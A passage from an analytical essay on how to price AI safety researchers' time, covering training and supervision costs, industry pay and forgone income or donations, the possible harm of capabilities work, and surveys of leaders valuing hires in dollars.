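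Some of the estimates are hard to believe. In the models, a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, produced 150 QARYs, at about $35 per QARY. The Center for AI Safety called its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and made most of them after only a moment's thought. The models help show which assumptions matter, such as the discount rate, but a neglectedness estimate should not use their costs per QARY.

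### Why senior researchers are harder to replace

The calculations so far concern newcomers, and the field has plenty of those. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The field is short of experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers, and Żurek found that research managers seem especially hard to hire.

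MATS heard much the same in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, which keeps out many promising juniors who might have learned to work independently. The interviews covered a selected group of organisations, and hiring managers may well overstate how rare good people are. But the limit on supervision would explain why organisations complain so much about hiring when there are so many graduates.

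This shortage also affects the cost of training. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, so the $40,800 cost of a fellow leaves out their time. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd described mentors as MATS's main client and said that strong ones seem much rarer than strong fellows. If a mentor spends four hours a week on a fellow for 12 weeks, that is 48 hours, or 2.4% of a 2,000-hour year. At METR's estimated cost of $600,000 a year, that time is worth $14,400, and including it would raise the cost of a fellow to $55,200.

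Even this may be too low, because the mentor's 48 hours are worth more than their pay if they would otherwise have made progress on a problem that few other people can work on. To calculate the replacement cost of a junior researcher, we would therefore need to know the value of a senior researcher's time, which is the kind of price we were trying to find.

Supervision also makes small differences between applicants matter more. 80,000 Hours gives an invented example in which each hire takes up $100,000 of a manager's time a year. One candidate would produce $150,000 of value and another $110,000. After subtracting the manager's time, their net values are $50,000 and $10,000, so a 36% difference in output becomes a fivefold difference in net value. A third candidate who produces $100,000 would add no net value. Salaries would reduce all three figures. An organisation can therefore reasonably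 leave a job empty even when it has several competent applicants.

It takes time to find out which candidate is better. In 2018 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, hired research analysts through a long application process followed by a paid trial. A staff member quoted by 80,000 Hours said it usually had no good idea who would suit the job until about two months into the in-person trial. Judging safety researchers may take longer. Some of the people MATS interviewed thought three-month fellowships were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. They put the most trust in having worked with someone directly, or in a strong recommendation from a colleague they knew.

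A larger budget can pay for more recruiters and more trials, but it can't easily shorten the process. As 80,000 Hours notes, search, selection and training happen one after another and can take over a year, and the employer has to start again if the new person is a bad fit. If each attempt takes one year and 50% of hires work out, filling the job takes two years on average. If only 25% work out, as in Mira's case, it takes four. The employer could try several people at once, but each would need a supervisor.

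Some teams have nevertheless grown quickly. Żurek reports that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in a year, and that Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four grantmakers to ten. Grantmaking is different from research, and some of those hires were presumably junior. Still, these cases suggest that an organisation willing to train people can expand faster than the hiring managers' complaints imply.

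AI may be widening the gap between junior and senior researchers. People MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers can tell when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. They expected demand for junior technical roles to fall within two to five years and demand for good research judgement to rise. If they are right, a trainee who can only carry out other people's experiments will be useful for less than the five years in the table, while one who goes on to choose research directions could be useful for much longer.

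Some of today's fellows will become senior researchers, so we can extend the formula to them. Suppose an additional junior researcher costs $204,000 to produce, as in the 25% row, and one in five can lead a team after six years. Training one such leader then costs about $1 million, excluding pay. The other four still do useful work, so charging the whole $1 million to the leader overstates the cost. The six years are a bigger obstacle than the money, because an employer that needs a team leader this year has to hire someone already experienced, from another safety organisation or from outside the field. The most obvious outside candidates are machine learning researchers at technology companies, who would usually have to take a pay cut.

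## What a researcher gives up by not working in industry

One kind of opportunity cost is the pay cut a researcher takes by leaving a technology company. A nonprofit researcher who turns down a company's offer accepts much the same loss. People also use the term for two other quantities, which can differ from the pay cut by hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for the same person.

### Income, donations and output

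Forgone income is what the researcher loses:

forgone income = industry offer − present pay

Both figures should cover a full year of salary, bonus and shares, and both should be either before tax or after it.

Forgone donations are what charities lose:

forgone donations = industry offer × (1 − tax rate) × share given away

When a researcher chooses a nonprofit job over an industry one, charities lose what the researcher would have donated from the industry salary, minus what they donate from the nonprofit salary. If the researcher would have kept all the industry pay, charities lose nothing.

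Forgone output is the products, papers and other work the researcher would have produced in industry, which everyone else loses. It has no formula as simple as those for the other two. A company that offers $800,000 presumably expects at least that much in return, but its return can differ from the value to society. An improvement that saves millions of users an hour each may be worth far more than the company earns from it, while work that only wins customers from a rival may be worth much less.

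### What AI companies pay

Published figures for AI pay measure different things. MobiusEngine Jobs' *AI jobs post a median $170,500 a year* covers US job advertisements from autumn 2026, and McMurray's *The highest paying AI jobs* analyses US visa filings made since the start of 2025. Both the advertisements and the filings give salaries but leave out shares. Cross's *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K* (2026) reports the base salaries OpenAI was advertising for robotics jobs.

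Company accounts include shares, but they average over all staff, including those in sales and administration. Fortune (2026) gave OpenAI's average share award for 2025, citing the Wall Street Journal. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reported a monthly cost per employee from Anthropic's updated prospectus, and the table shows this multiplied by 12 to give an annual figure. The figure for OpenAI's UK office comes from McMurray.

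| Whose pay | Amount per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineers, US advertisements | $205,000 (median) | Midpoint of advertised salary |
| Anthropic, visa filings | $264,000 (average) | Salary |
| OpenAI, robotics engineers | Up to $500,000 | Salary |
| Anthropic, all staff, third quarter of 2026 | $1.28 million (average) | Total compensation cost |
| OpenAI, all staff, 2025 | $1.5 million (average) | Shares only |
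| OpenAI, 110 UK staff, 2025 | Over $3 million (average) | Wages, plus over $2 million in shares |

Most of the pay at these companies seems to be in shares. Anthropic's average total pay is nearly five times the average salary in its visa filings, though the two averages cover different people. A few very large awards can pull up an average, so the typical employee probably gets less than these totals, but researchers may well get more than their colleagues in sales. For an experienced researcher at a frontier company (one that builds the most advanced models), a salary of $400,000 plus several hundred thousand dollars a year in shares seems a fair guess.

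Most AI researchers have earned far less than that. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. From 2011 to 2021, men in industry averaged $158,000 a year and women $113,000, in 2015 dollars. The top 1% in industry were earning about $1.9 million by 2021.

Akcigit and colleagues estimated that researchers who left a university for industry earned 63% more three years later than similar researchers who moved between universities. At that rate, an academic who could earn $100,000 at another university gives up about $63,000 a year by staying out of industry. The estimate uses moves made between 2004 and 2018, so the gap is probably wider now.

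The best-known figures are much larger. In July 2025, reports said Meta was offering top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million to join its new superintelligence lab. Sam Altman of OpenAI confirmed that Meta was making offers, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said they were real. But a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), an essay on who sets the price of AI talent.

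Packages like these usually pay out over several years. If $100 million arrives evenly over four years, it is $25 million a year, and someone who leaves after the first year normally loses the rest. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta a year after being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

A handful of such packages is weak evidence of what other researchers could earn. Suppose 5,000 researchers earn $600,000 each and ten more earn $25 million each. The ten raise the average by about 8%, to $649,000, but leave the median at $600,000. Unless a safety researcher has a nine-figure offer, the median is a much better guide to what they are giving up.

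### A worked example

Suppose a researcher earns $200,000 a year at a nonprofit, and a frontier company offers $400,000 in salary plus shares worth $500,000 a year at the current price.

The shares are worth less than the same amount in cash, because the price may fall and the researcher may leave before receiving them all. This example counts them at 80% of their current price, or $400,000. Anthropic's first days on the stock market suggest that a discount of this size is reasonable. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), its shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026 and closed at $87.64 on their third day of trading, a fall of 21%.

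The example also assumes that tax takes 45% of the company pay and 30% of the nonprofit pay, which are rough guesses for a single person in California. It assumes that the researcher would give away 20% of after-tax income at the company and gives nothing now.

| | At the nonprofit | At the company | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay before tax | $200,000 | $800,000 | $600,000 |
| Tax | $60,000 | $360,000 | $300,000 |
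| Pay after tax | $140,000 | $440,000 | $300,000 |
| Donations | $0 | $88,000 | $88,000 |

A researcher who doesn't work in industry forgoes $600,000 in income before tax. The researcher loses half of that, and governments lose the other half in tax. Charities lose $88,000, about a seventh of the pre-tax income.

Tax relief could make the donation larger. If the researcher could deduct the whole gift at the 45% rate, giving up $88,000 of spending would fund a gift of $160,000. Limits on deductions usually make the gift smaller than this.

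An employer's matching scheme can make a bigger difference. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its programme for donating shares, according to Canelakes. For each share pledged, the company adds three for longer-serving employees and one for newer ones. The next table applies those matches to the example, assuming the donations are in shares. In the bottom row, the researcher gives away the whole after-tax value of the shares.

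| Share of after-tax income donated | No match | 1-for-1 match | 3-for-1 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $44,000 | $88,000 | $176,000 |
| 20% | $88,000 | $176,000 | $352,000 |
| 50% | $220,000 | $440,000 | $880,000 |

Forgone donations can range from nothing to more than the researcher's entire industry pay, because an employer may match what its employees give. Losing the match is a loss to charity only if the company keeps the shares it would have given. Anthropic has also put 5% of its stock into a fund for public benefit, and it might have given more through that fund if its employees had pledged less.

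The fraction donated is the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on what someone would have done in a job they never took. Even people who have the money can change their minds. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their personal shares, but the company describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

The money may also arrive late or go to causes other than AI safety. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no payout deadline. Pollard also found that global health and animal welfare groups hope to receive some of the money. If the researcher would have given $88,000 to buy malaria nets, forgoing the industry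 job reduces charitable donations by that amount but does not reduce funding for AI safety.

### The pay cut as a donation in kind

The researcher in the example, who accepts $200,000 instead of $800,000, could be described as donating the $600,000 difference to the nonprofit. Suppose the nonprofit paid the full $800,000 and the researcher gave $600,000 back. Leaving tax aside, the researcher would do the same work, and both would end up with the same amount of money as they do now. Only the nonprofit's accounts would change, showing an extra $600,000 of salary and an extra $600,000 of donations.

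The gift's market price is $600,000, but the nonprofit may value it at much less. If it could have hired someone equally good for $250,000, the researcher, who earns $200,000, has saved it $50,000. The gift is worth the full $600,000 only if the nonprofit would have paid $800,000 to get this person.

Economists have another explanation for the pay cut, called a compensating differential, which is a difference in pay that makes up for other differences between jobs. Employers have to pay more for dangerous or unpleasant work, and can pay less for work that people enjoy or believe in. On this explanation, the researcher spends part of the $600,000 on a more meaningful job, much as someone might take lower pay to live near the sea.

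It is hard to measure how much pay researchers give up for freedom by comparing people in different jobs, because the most able researchers often get more of both. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) avoided this problem by asking biologists finishing postdoctoral posts about all the job offers they had received, then comparing the offers made to each person. Employers that allowed scientists to publish their findings offered about 25% less than employers that didn't.

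When Stern compared salaries without adjusting for who had received each offer, the discount disappeared. Comparing average pay in AI safety with average pay in industry would have the same problem. The gap between the averages would understate what safety researchers gave up if they could have earned more than the average industry employee, and overstate it if they would have earned less.

Stern's 25% is an imprecise estimate. The salary analysis used 123 offers, and more than nine in ten allowed publication, so the comparison probably depends on about a dozen that didn't. The discount also became smaller and less certain when Stern left out academic jobs.

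In *Accepting Lower Salaries for Meaningful Work*, Hu and Hirsh (2017) asked 245 Americans to name one job they would find meaningful and one they would find meaningless, and to give the lowest salary they would accept for each. On average, people said they would accept 32% less for the meaningful job. Hu and Hirsh treat this as an upper limit, since most real choices are between jobs that differ less in meaning. The jobs were also hypothetical, and people may be less willing to give up pay when they have a real offer.

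In a second study, Hu and Hirsh gave people a job description and asked half of them to write about how the job could be meaningful. For the job of lawyer, this lowered the average salary people would accept from about $65,000 to $51,000. It made no clear difference for schoolteacher or delivery driver jobs, which suggests that the value people put on meaning depends a lot on the job.

If these percentages applied to the worked example, the researcher would accept $200,000 to $256,000 less for more meaningful or more open research. That is a third to two-fifths of the pay cut, and the remaining $344,000 to $400,000 would look more like a gift. But the percentages come from biologists whose offers averaged about $60,000 and from online survey participants. Both groups may behave very differently from someone choosing between $200,000 and $800,000. Many people at frontier companies also find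 their work meaningful, which would reduce the nonprofit's advantage.

In a count of a field's resources, the researcher's motive matters less than whether other people would do the same job equally well for $200,000. Donors often enjoy giving, and their donations still count in full. If many people would do the job equally well for $200,000, that is the market price of this work, and the company's offer is the price of a different job. If nobody else would, the pay cut has given the nonprofit something it could not otherwise have bought for that money.

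### Equal work at unequal prices

Forgone income is a flawed measure of what a researcher contributes because it depends on skills the safety work may not use. Suppose three people at a nonprofit do equally useful research for $200,000 each. Their best alternatives are a machine learning job at JPMorgan, a technical job at Jump Trading, and the frontier company's offer in the worked example. In the visa filings McMurray analysed, salaries average $175,000 at JPMorgan and $300,000 at Jump. Excluding bonuses, their forgone incomes are −$25,000, $100,000 and $600,000.

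A governance researcher who trained as a historian might have no industry offer. Measured by forgone income, a year of their work would then be worth little or nothing, even if they were the only person in the field who understood how earlier arms treaties worked.

Even among technical researchers, the method favours those who publish many papers at AI conferences. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer science researchers and found that these papers predict a move to a top technology company more strongly than a move to a university. A researcher with many of them is therefore likely to have a high forgone income. Someone who spends the same years on private safety tests for a government may do equally valuable work but publish fewer papers.

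Most researchers don't have an industry offer, so someone has to guess what they could earn. If a nonprofit researcher earning $200,000 would have a one-in-four chance of getting an $800,000 industry job and would otherwise earn $250,000 elsewhere, the expected forgone income is $187,500. Treating the $800,000 job as certain would more than triple that, to $600,000.

Forgone income also changes with the stock market. If the frontier company's share price halved, the offer in the worked example would fall to $600,000 and the researcher's forgone income to $400,000, although the research would be the same. 宁明亮Seerning argues that very high pay belongs to a position more than to the person in it. Companies pay extra for people who can fix whatever is currently holding them back, and bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. When the bottleneck changes, the extra pay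 goes to different positions. How long companies can keep paying it depends on their cash, and the four largest cloud companies planned to spend over $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026.

If this is right, part of the $600,000 reflects rivalry between companies. A company might pay an extra $300,000 to keep someone from working for a competitor, even if society would get the same products either way.

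Many safety researchers at frontier companies probably give up little or no income by working on safety, since Anthropic's top advertised salary for alignment research matches OpenAI's for robotics engineers. If we valued a year of research by the income the researcher gave up, a year of their work would be worth roughly zero, while a year of work by the nonprofit researcher in the example would be worth $600,000.

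The solution is to add the researcher's actual pay to the pay they give up. The nonprofit researcher then counts for $200,000 + $600,000 = $800,000, the same as a company safety researcher who earns $800,000 and gives up nothing. This sum is the market value of the researcher's time. It corrects one of the main faults of employment cost by treating dedicated and well-paid staff alike. But it still assigns only $175,000 to the person who could have worked at JPMorgan, however good their research is.

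### When the other job may do harm

All of this assumes that the researcher's industry work would have been useful to society. Many people in AI safety think that some industry work makes the world more dangerous, particularly capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. If such work leaves less time to solve safety problems, a researcher who refuses to do it provides a benefit on top of any safety research they do.

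The size of that benefit depends on what the company does next. If it hires someone almost as good, most of the work goes ahead anyway. A rough formula is

forgone output = (value to the company + effect on everyone else) × share of the work that nobody else would do

Suppose the researcher's work is worth $800,000 a year to the company and has no effect on anyone else. If the company can find a substitute who does 90% as much, society loses only $80,000 a year when the researcher stays away. If the work also does $1 million a year of expected harm, its net value is −$200,000, and society gains $20,000 a year when the researcher stays away. This leaves out the value of what the substitute would otherwise have done, which might be anything from safety research to a job unrelated to AI.

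In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, and thinks the filing plays down the danger. Someone who agrees could reasonably put the harm from capabilities research far above $1 million per researcher-year, although nobody knows how to estimate it with any confidence.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the company to the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, and requires it to balance that aim against shareholders' financial interests. A filing meant to sell shares is weak evidence that the work is beneficial, but there is a serious argument that it is. Advanced AI could speed up medicine and other science. Safety researchers also need powerful models to study, and if rivals are going to build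 such models anyway, it may be better for a more careful company to stay among the leaders.

The case for joining is also weaker if rivals would make the same progress anyway, because one more capabilities researcher at the careful company would then bring forward few of AI's benefits, though they would also do little harm. The strongest reason to join would be to make that company more influential or more careful, and a new engineer may have little say in either.

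People can also disagree about whether more ordinary effects are good or bad. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after moving from a university to industry, researchers published 64% fewer papers and obtained several times as many patents, compared with those who moved between universities. The drop in papers would be a loss to someone who values open science, but it might please someone who worries that published capabilities research helps every developer, including the most reckless.

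Much industry work has nothing to do with frontier capabilities. If a researcher turns down a job detecting fraud at a bank, society probably loses useful work. Whether society loses or gains depends on the particular job, so an estimator can't assume the same answer for the whole field.

Donations can also outweigh the harm. In the example with $1 million of harm, taking the job costs society $20,000 a year, while the researcher's donations are worth $88,000 to charity. Taking the job then looks better than staying out of industry, before counting the safety research that the nonprofit would lose. If the harm is $2 million, taking the job costs society $120,000, which is more than the donations are worth.

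## What leaders and funders say a hire is worth in donations

Someone choosing between safety research and earning to give needs to know how large a donation would do as much good as their research. The researcher in the worked example could have donated $88,000 a year from an industry salary, but the research could be worth more or less than that. One way to estimate its value is to ask people who hire or fund researchers how much money they would accept in place of a researcher.

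The donation value is the only one of the four prices meant to measure the exchange rate v directly. If a well-informed leader would be equally happy with an extra researcher for a year or an extra $500,000, then v is $500,000, whatever the researcher earns. It is hard to word the question so that the answer measures v. Most published answers also come from leaders of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. AI safety is one of its main causes, but many of the employees these leaders had in mind did other work.

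### Three years without a recent hire

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a survey of 38 people, mostly senior staff, many of whom were attending a leaders' forum in California. They had to imagine that a typical recent hire had been unavailable, to them or anyone else, for another three years, and estimate how much money they would have needed that day to make up for the loss.

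The following year's survey, 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), had 37 respondents. Its question was slightly different, in that the hire had to stop working for three years, both for the respondent's organisation and for anyone else. The table uses the 2018 report's figures for both years.

| Hire and year | Answers | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
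|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, 2017 | 23 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1.3 million | $1 million |
| Junior, 2018 | 26 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $1.05 million | $3.21 million |
| Senior, 2017 | 24 | $500,000 | $1 million | $8.2 million | $19 million |
| Senior, 2018 | 27 | $380,000 | $3 million | $7.4 million | $20 million |

Dividing the 2018 medians by three gives $150,000 a year for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. The means are much higher because a few people gave very large answers. In 2017, the mean for junior hires was above the 90th percentile. The original 2017 report gives a slightly different senior mean, $7.6 million, which falls to $3.6 million without one outlier. If 24 people answered, the outlier must have been about $100 million.

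The senior median tripled in a year, while the mean and the 10th percentile both fell. With about 25 answers, a few new respondents can easily move the median this much. 80,000 Hours considered the two years' results very similar and became more confident in the 2017 figures. But it surveyed many of the same organisations both times and sent the 2018 survey to the 2017 participants, so the similar results mostly show that these people hadn't changed their minds.

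Few of the hires were safety researchers. Typical junior hires were research assistants, events organisers, administrators and web developers, and typical senior hires were chief executives and directors of operations or research. Only five of the 37 respondents in 2018 came from organisations working mainly on AI: AI Impacts, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind, MIRI and OpenAI. A few others worked at institutes that studied AI among other risks.

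Another question from 2017 gives a rough check on these answers. Eighteen leaders estimated how much more good their organisation would do if its funding doubled for three years. The median was 28%, compared with 40% for doubling the pool of job applicants, adjusted for quality. Suppose an organisation's budget is $2 million a year, so doubling it for three years would cost $6 million. If returns diminish logarithmically, an extra $450,000 would increase the good it does by about 3%, and an extra $3 million by about 16%. One junior employee in a team of 15 could plausibly add 3%, and a director 16%. The high dollar values are therefore at least compatible with what leaders of small organisations said about funding, though both sets of answers could be wrong.

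### What Open Philanthropy should pay for a safety researcher

In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours also asked how much Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) should be willing to pay to add each of five kinds of recruit to the community immediately. One was someone who could get a job doing technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. Eighteen people answered.

| Person added | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
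|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety researcher | $350,000 | $2.5 million | $3.29 million | $8.2 million |
| AI strategy researcher | $190,000 | $1.43 million | $3.95 million | $10 million |
| Senior US government security staffer working on AI | $450,000 | $2.5 million | $11.83 million | $21.5 million |
| Policy researcher on catastrophic biological risks | $250,000 | $950,000 | $1.6 million | $3.8 million |
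| China specialist starting a master's in public policy | $70,000 | $1 million | $2.13 million | $5.9 million |

Extreme answers affect the figures for technical researchers less than those for most other roles. The mean answer for researchers is about 1.3 times the median, compared with nearly five times for the government staffer. Still, the 90th percentile for researchers is 23 times the 10th, and with 18 answers, each of those percentiles depends on about two people.

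A wide range is more worrying here than in the questions about recent hires, because everyone was pricing the same imaginary researcher for the same funder. The differences must come from disagreement about the value of the work or from different readings of the question. With recent hires, different answers could all be right, since an events organiser at one charity may be worth ten times as much as a web developer at another.

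One ambiguity in the survey is what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. 80,000 Hours suggests that some respondents may have pictured Open Philanthropy cutting that year's grants for effective altruism and the long-term future, while others pictured it giving up its least valuable future grant, perhaps one for global health in 30 years.

In the same survey, leaders compared donations to several funds, and the median ratings imply that a dollar for the Long-Term Future Fund did about 33 times as much good as a dollar for global development. At that ratio, $2.5 million for global development does as much good as about $75,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund. Two people who agreed about the value of a safety researcher could therefore have given answers 33 times apart if they pictured donations to different funds. The true gap was probably smaller, because individual views on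 the funds varied widely and not everyone would have pictured one of these two extremes.

It is also unclear what the new person adds. Someone able to get a job at DeepMind might take a position that another good researcher would otherwise have filled. The community then gains the difference between what the two would achieve in that job, plus whatever the other researcher does instead. A respondent who imagined a new job would have given a higher price.

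The question also doesn't specify whether the $2.5 million includes salary. It is most naturally read as a one-time payment by Open Philanthropy for the person to appear, with an employer paying them afterwards, so the $2.5 million is on top of the cost of employing them. In the Oxford Prioritisation Project's early model, a MIRI researcher's whole career costs about $1.8 million. Adding the two figures makes the career worth $4.3 million, or 2.4 times its cost. If respondents meant the $2.5 million to include pay, the career is worth only 1.4 times its cost. Neither ratio seems outlandish, although $2.5 million sounds huge next to a salary.

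### From a career to a year

The question about recent hires covered three years, but a person added to the community may work for decades. We need a career length and a discount rate to convert the $2.5 million into a value per year. The 2018 survey included two questions about discounting.

In the first, 80,000 Hours asked what donation in three years would be as valuable as $100,000 today. The median answer implied a discount rate of 16% a year, which makes $100,000 now worth as much as about $156,000 in three years. The median rate in 2017 was 14%. In 2018, nearly half the respondents gave a rate above 20%, and six gave a rate above 50%.

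The second question concerned people. Respondents thought of their last good hire and chose a delay, X years, such that two equally able people arriving X years later would be as good as that one person arriving on time. The implied discount rate r solves

(1 + r)^X = 2

The median delay was two years, which implies an annual rate, r, of about 41%. The middle 80% of the 24 answers implied rates from 12% to 169%. Three people said six months, which implies 300%.

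The next table applies several discount rates to the answers about technical safety researchers, over a 30-year career with the first year undiscounted.

| Discount rate | 30 years count as | 10th percentile, per year | Median, per year | 90th percentile, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 years | $12,000 | $83,000 | $273,000 |
| 10% | 10.4 years | $34,000 | $241,000 | $791,000 |
| 16% | 7.2 years | $49,000 | $349,000 | $1.14 million |
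| 41% | 3.4 years | $102,000 | $727,000 | $2.38 million |

The median answer can therefore mean anything from $83,000 to $727,000 a year. The 41% rate is probably too high, although it seems the obvious one to use because it is about people. A few respondents told 80,000 Hours that a second hire with identical skills would have been of little use to them. Someone who reasons like this will accept only a short delay, which raises the implied rate for reasons unrelated to urgency.

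The 16% rate may be too high for the field as a whole, because a charity may badly need a donation this year only because it is about to run out of money. 80,000 Hours had very low confidence in the donation rates and serious concerns about both sets of answers.

A rate of 10% to 20% seems reasonable for safety research, since most people in the field think early work matters more. The Center for AI Safety's models used 20%, which gives about $418,000 a year. On that basis, the median respondent valued a researcher at roughly $240,000 to $420,000 a year, probably on top of pay. These figures are in 2018 dollars and reflect opinions from that year, and the field has since become much larger and better paid.

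The discount rate also affects how the researcher compares with the recent hires. At 41%, a 30-year career counts for only about 1.6 times as much as three years, which helps explain why leaders wanted $3 million for losing a senior hire for three years but would pay only $2.5 million for a researcher's entire career. At 10%, the senior hire comes to about $1.1 million a year, the researcher to $241,000 and the junior hire to $164,000. Respondents were presumably thinking of a researcher early in their career, although the question didn't specify seniority.

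### Answers given in a couple of minutes

In 2019, after a public debate about the results, 80,000 Hours advised job seekers, employers and funders in *why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* not to rely on the precise numbers. It had the impression that most people had answered after only a couple of minutes' thought. It thought they were "pretty likely" to be mistaken, either about what they would do if they really faced the choice or about whether that would be right.

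Some of the likely mistakes would make the answers too high. Leaders can easily imagine losing a colleague, but it takes them longer to think of all the ways their team would adapt, or of everything it could do with an extra million dollars. They may also overrate the people they chose to hire, or want their organisation's work to look valuable. And they may forget that the employee's departure would free up managers' time.

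Other mistakes would make the answers too low. Some leaders may have felt uncomfortable naming a huge sum, or worried that it would put donors off by making donations seem unimportant. A leader thinking about a junior employee's next three years may also overlook that the person could become a manager, or later do useful work somewhere else. On balance, 80,000 Hours thought mistakes probably made the estimates too high.

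Respondents in 2018 may also have remembered the previous year's results. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that people had widely discussed and largely accepted the 2017 figures. A leader who had read that a senior hire was worth $1 million might well have started from that number and adjusted it, even if it came from other people's hurried guesses.

Some respondents misread the questions. According to 80,000 Hours, many people in 2017 answered one of the trickier questions with 1/x when they meant x. In 2018, some considered only the benefits to their own organisation when they should have considered the whole world.

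The question's wording caused trouble even for careful readers because it didn't say whether to subtract the employee's pay. If a junior employee cost $100,000 a year, the median answer of $450,000 for three years means the work was worth $250,000 a year if the leader subtracted pay, and $150,000 if not.

The question was also about extra donations. 80,000 Hours noted that leaders would have answered differently about money from their existing budgets. It had not asked them to consider what else their employees or donors could do. It concluded that the figures were higher than funders should pay to enable an organisation to hire someone.

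80,000 Hours still drew the modest conclusion from the surveys that leaders think recent hires add a great deal, plausibly more than a six-figure donation to the same organisation every year. That seems a fair description of what leaders believed, but it is weak evidence about what a safety researcher is worth, because most of these leaders did not employ one.

### The genie question

80,000 Hours also drafted a replacement question, in which a genie offers respondents a choice when they are about to make their next junior or senior hire. The genie can create a new applicant who is better than the next best applicant by the same percentage as their last hire seemed to be when they were choosing. This new applicant will live a normal life and may later do useful work elsewhere. Alternatively, the genie can distribute $X among any organisations or people the respondents name. Respondents would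 give the value of X at which they would be indifferent between the two options.

This fixes several faults. Both options are gains, so loss aversion can't distort the comparison. The money can go wherever it would do the most good, so a leader whose own organisation is well funded has no reason to treat it as nearly worthless. The respondent also has to compare the new hire with the next best applicant, and to judge the hire as they would appear before starting work.

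However, the question is long, and 80,000 Hours warned that a more convoluted question is harder to answer by intuition. People also find it easier to judge a real colleague than an imaginary applicant. The draft question had not been piloted when 80,000 Hours published it. It also still asks for the value of a whole career, so the problem of discounting remains.

A simpler version of the question might work better for a neglectedness estimate. One could ask safety funders how much extra money for the best unfunded safety projects would do as much good as one more year of work by a research engineer of typical ability whose pay is already covered. The answer would be in dollars per year and need no adjustment for salary.

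### First choice, second choice or an empty post

A later survey separated some of the questions that the earlier ones had mixed together. Moss and Sleegers (2025), in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, reported answers from 25 people at a 2024 meeting of decision-makers in effective altruism. They asked about a typical junior and a typical senior hire in three ways:

| What respondents compared with money | Junior hire, mean | Senior hire, mean |
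|---|---|---|
| Hiring the first-choice applicant instead of the second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the post instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Someone with the same lifetime potential joining the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The money would compensate the organisation in the first two rows and go to the whole community in the third, for example by adding to a major funder's assets.

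The first two rows show how much a hire's value depends on whether somebody else is available. An organization that loses its first-choice applicant loses about a third of the post's value if the second choice will take the job, and all of it if the post stays empty. A leader could therefore truthfully say that a junior employee is worth $272,222 and that hiring this particular person rather than the second choice is worth $88,737.

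The median value of a second-choice junior applicant was $95,000. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that ran the survey, thought this might be close to the cost of making a hire. If so, an organisation whose first-choice junior candidate turns it down could reasonably hire nobody.

These figures are hard to annualise because respondents weren't told how long the post would stay empty. Filling a junior post is worth $272,222 a year if they imagined it empty for one year, but about $91,000 a year if they imagined three. They also weren't told whether the organisation would keep the salary it saved.

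The third row covers a lifetime, like the Open Philanthropy question. Spread over 30 years at a 10% discount rate, its values come to about $196,000 a year for a junior hire and $705,000 for a senior one. The 2018 mean for a technical safety researcher, converted the same way, is $317,000 a year, again between the two.

According to Rethink Priorities, the third row implies that a project should be worth $2 million a year if it brings in one typical junior employee a year who would not otherwise have joined. That is about ten times the $204,000 that an additional MATS researcher costs if a quarter of fellows would not otherwise have joined. Training programmes might therefore be a very good bargain, although an average MATS fellow may not be as good as a typical hire, who has already beaten many other applicants, and the mean of $2 million depends heavily on the highest answers.

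Rethink Priorities emphasised means because it thought they better captured the total value of many hires, but warned that they can far exceed the value of a typical hire. These means also give each respondent equal weight, so an organisation that makes one hire a year counts as much as one that makes 20. To value a whole field, it would be better to weight each answer by the number of people it describes.

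The answers to each question typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, which also covered funding needs, skills, outreach and how to divide resources between causes. Some said the questions were too difficult or that they might change their answers with more time. The organisers had chosen attendees with a focus on branding and funding decisions, so the group represented research managers even less well than the earlier groups. A shorter survey of other organisations found no sign of lower values, but only about five organisations answered these questions.

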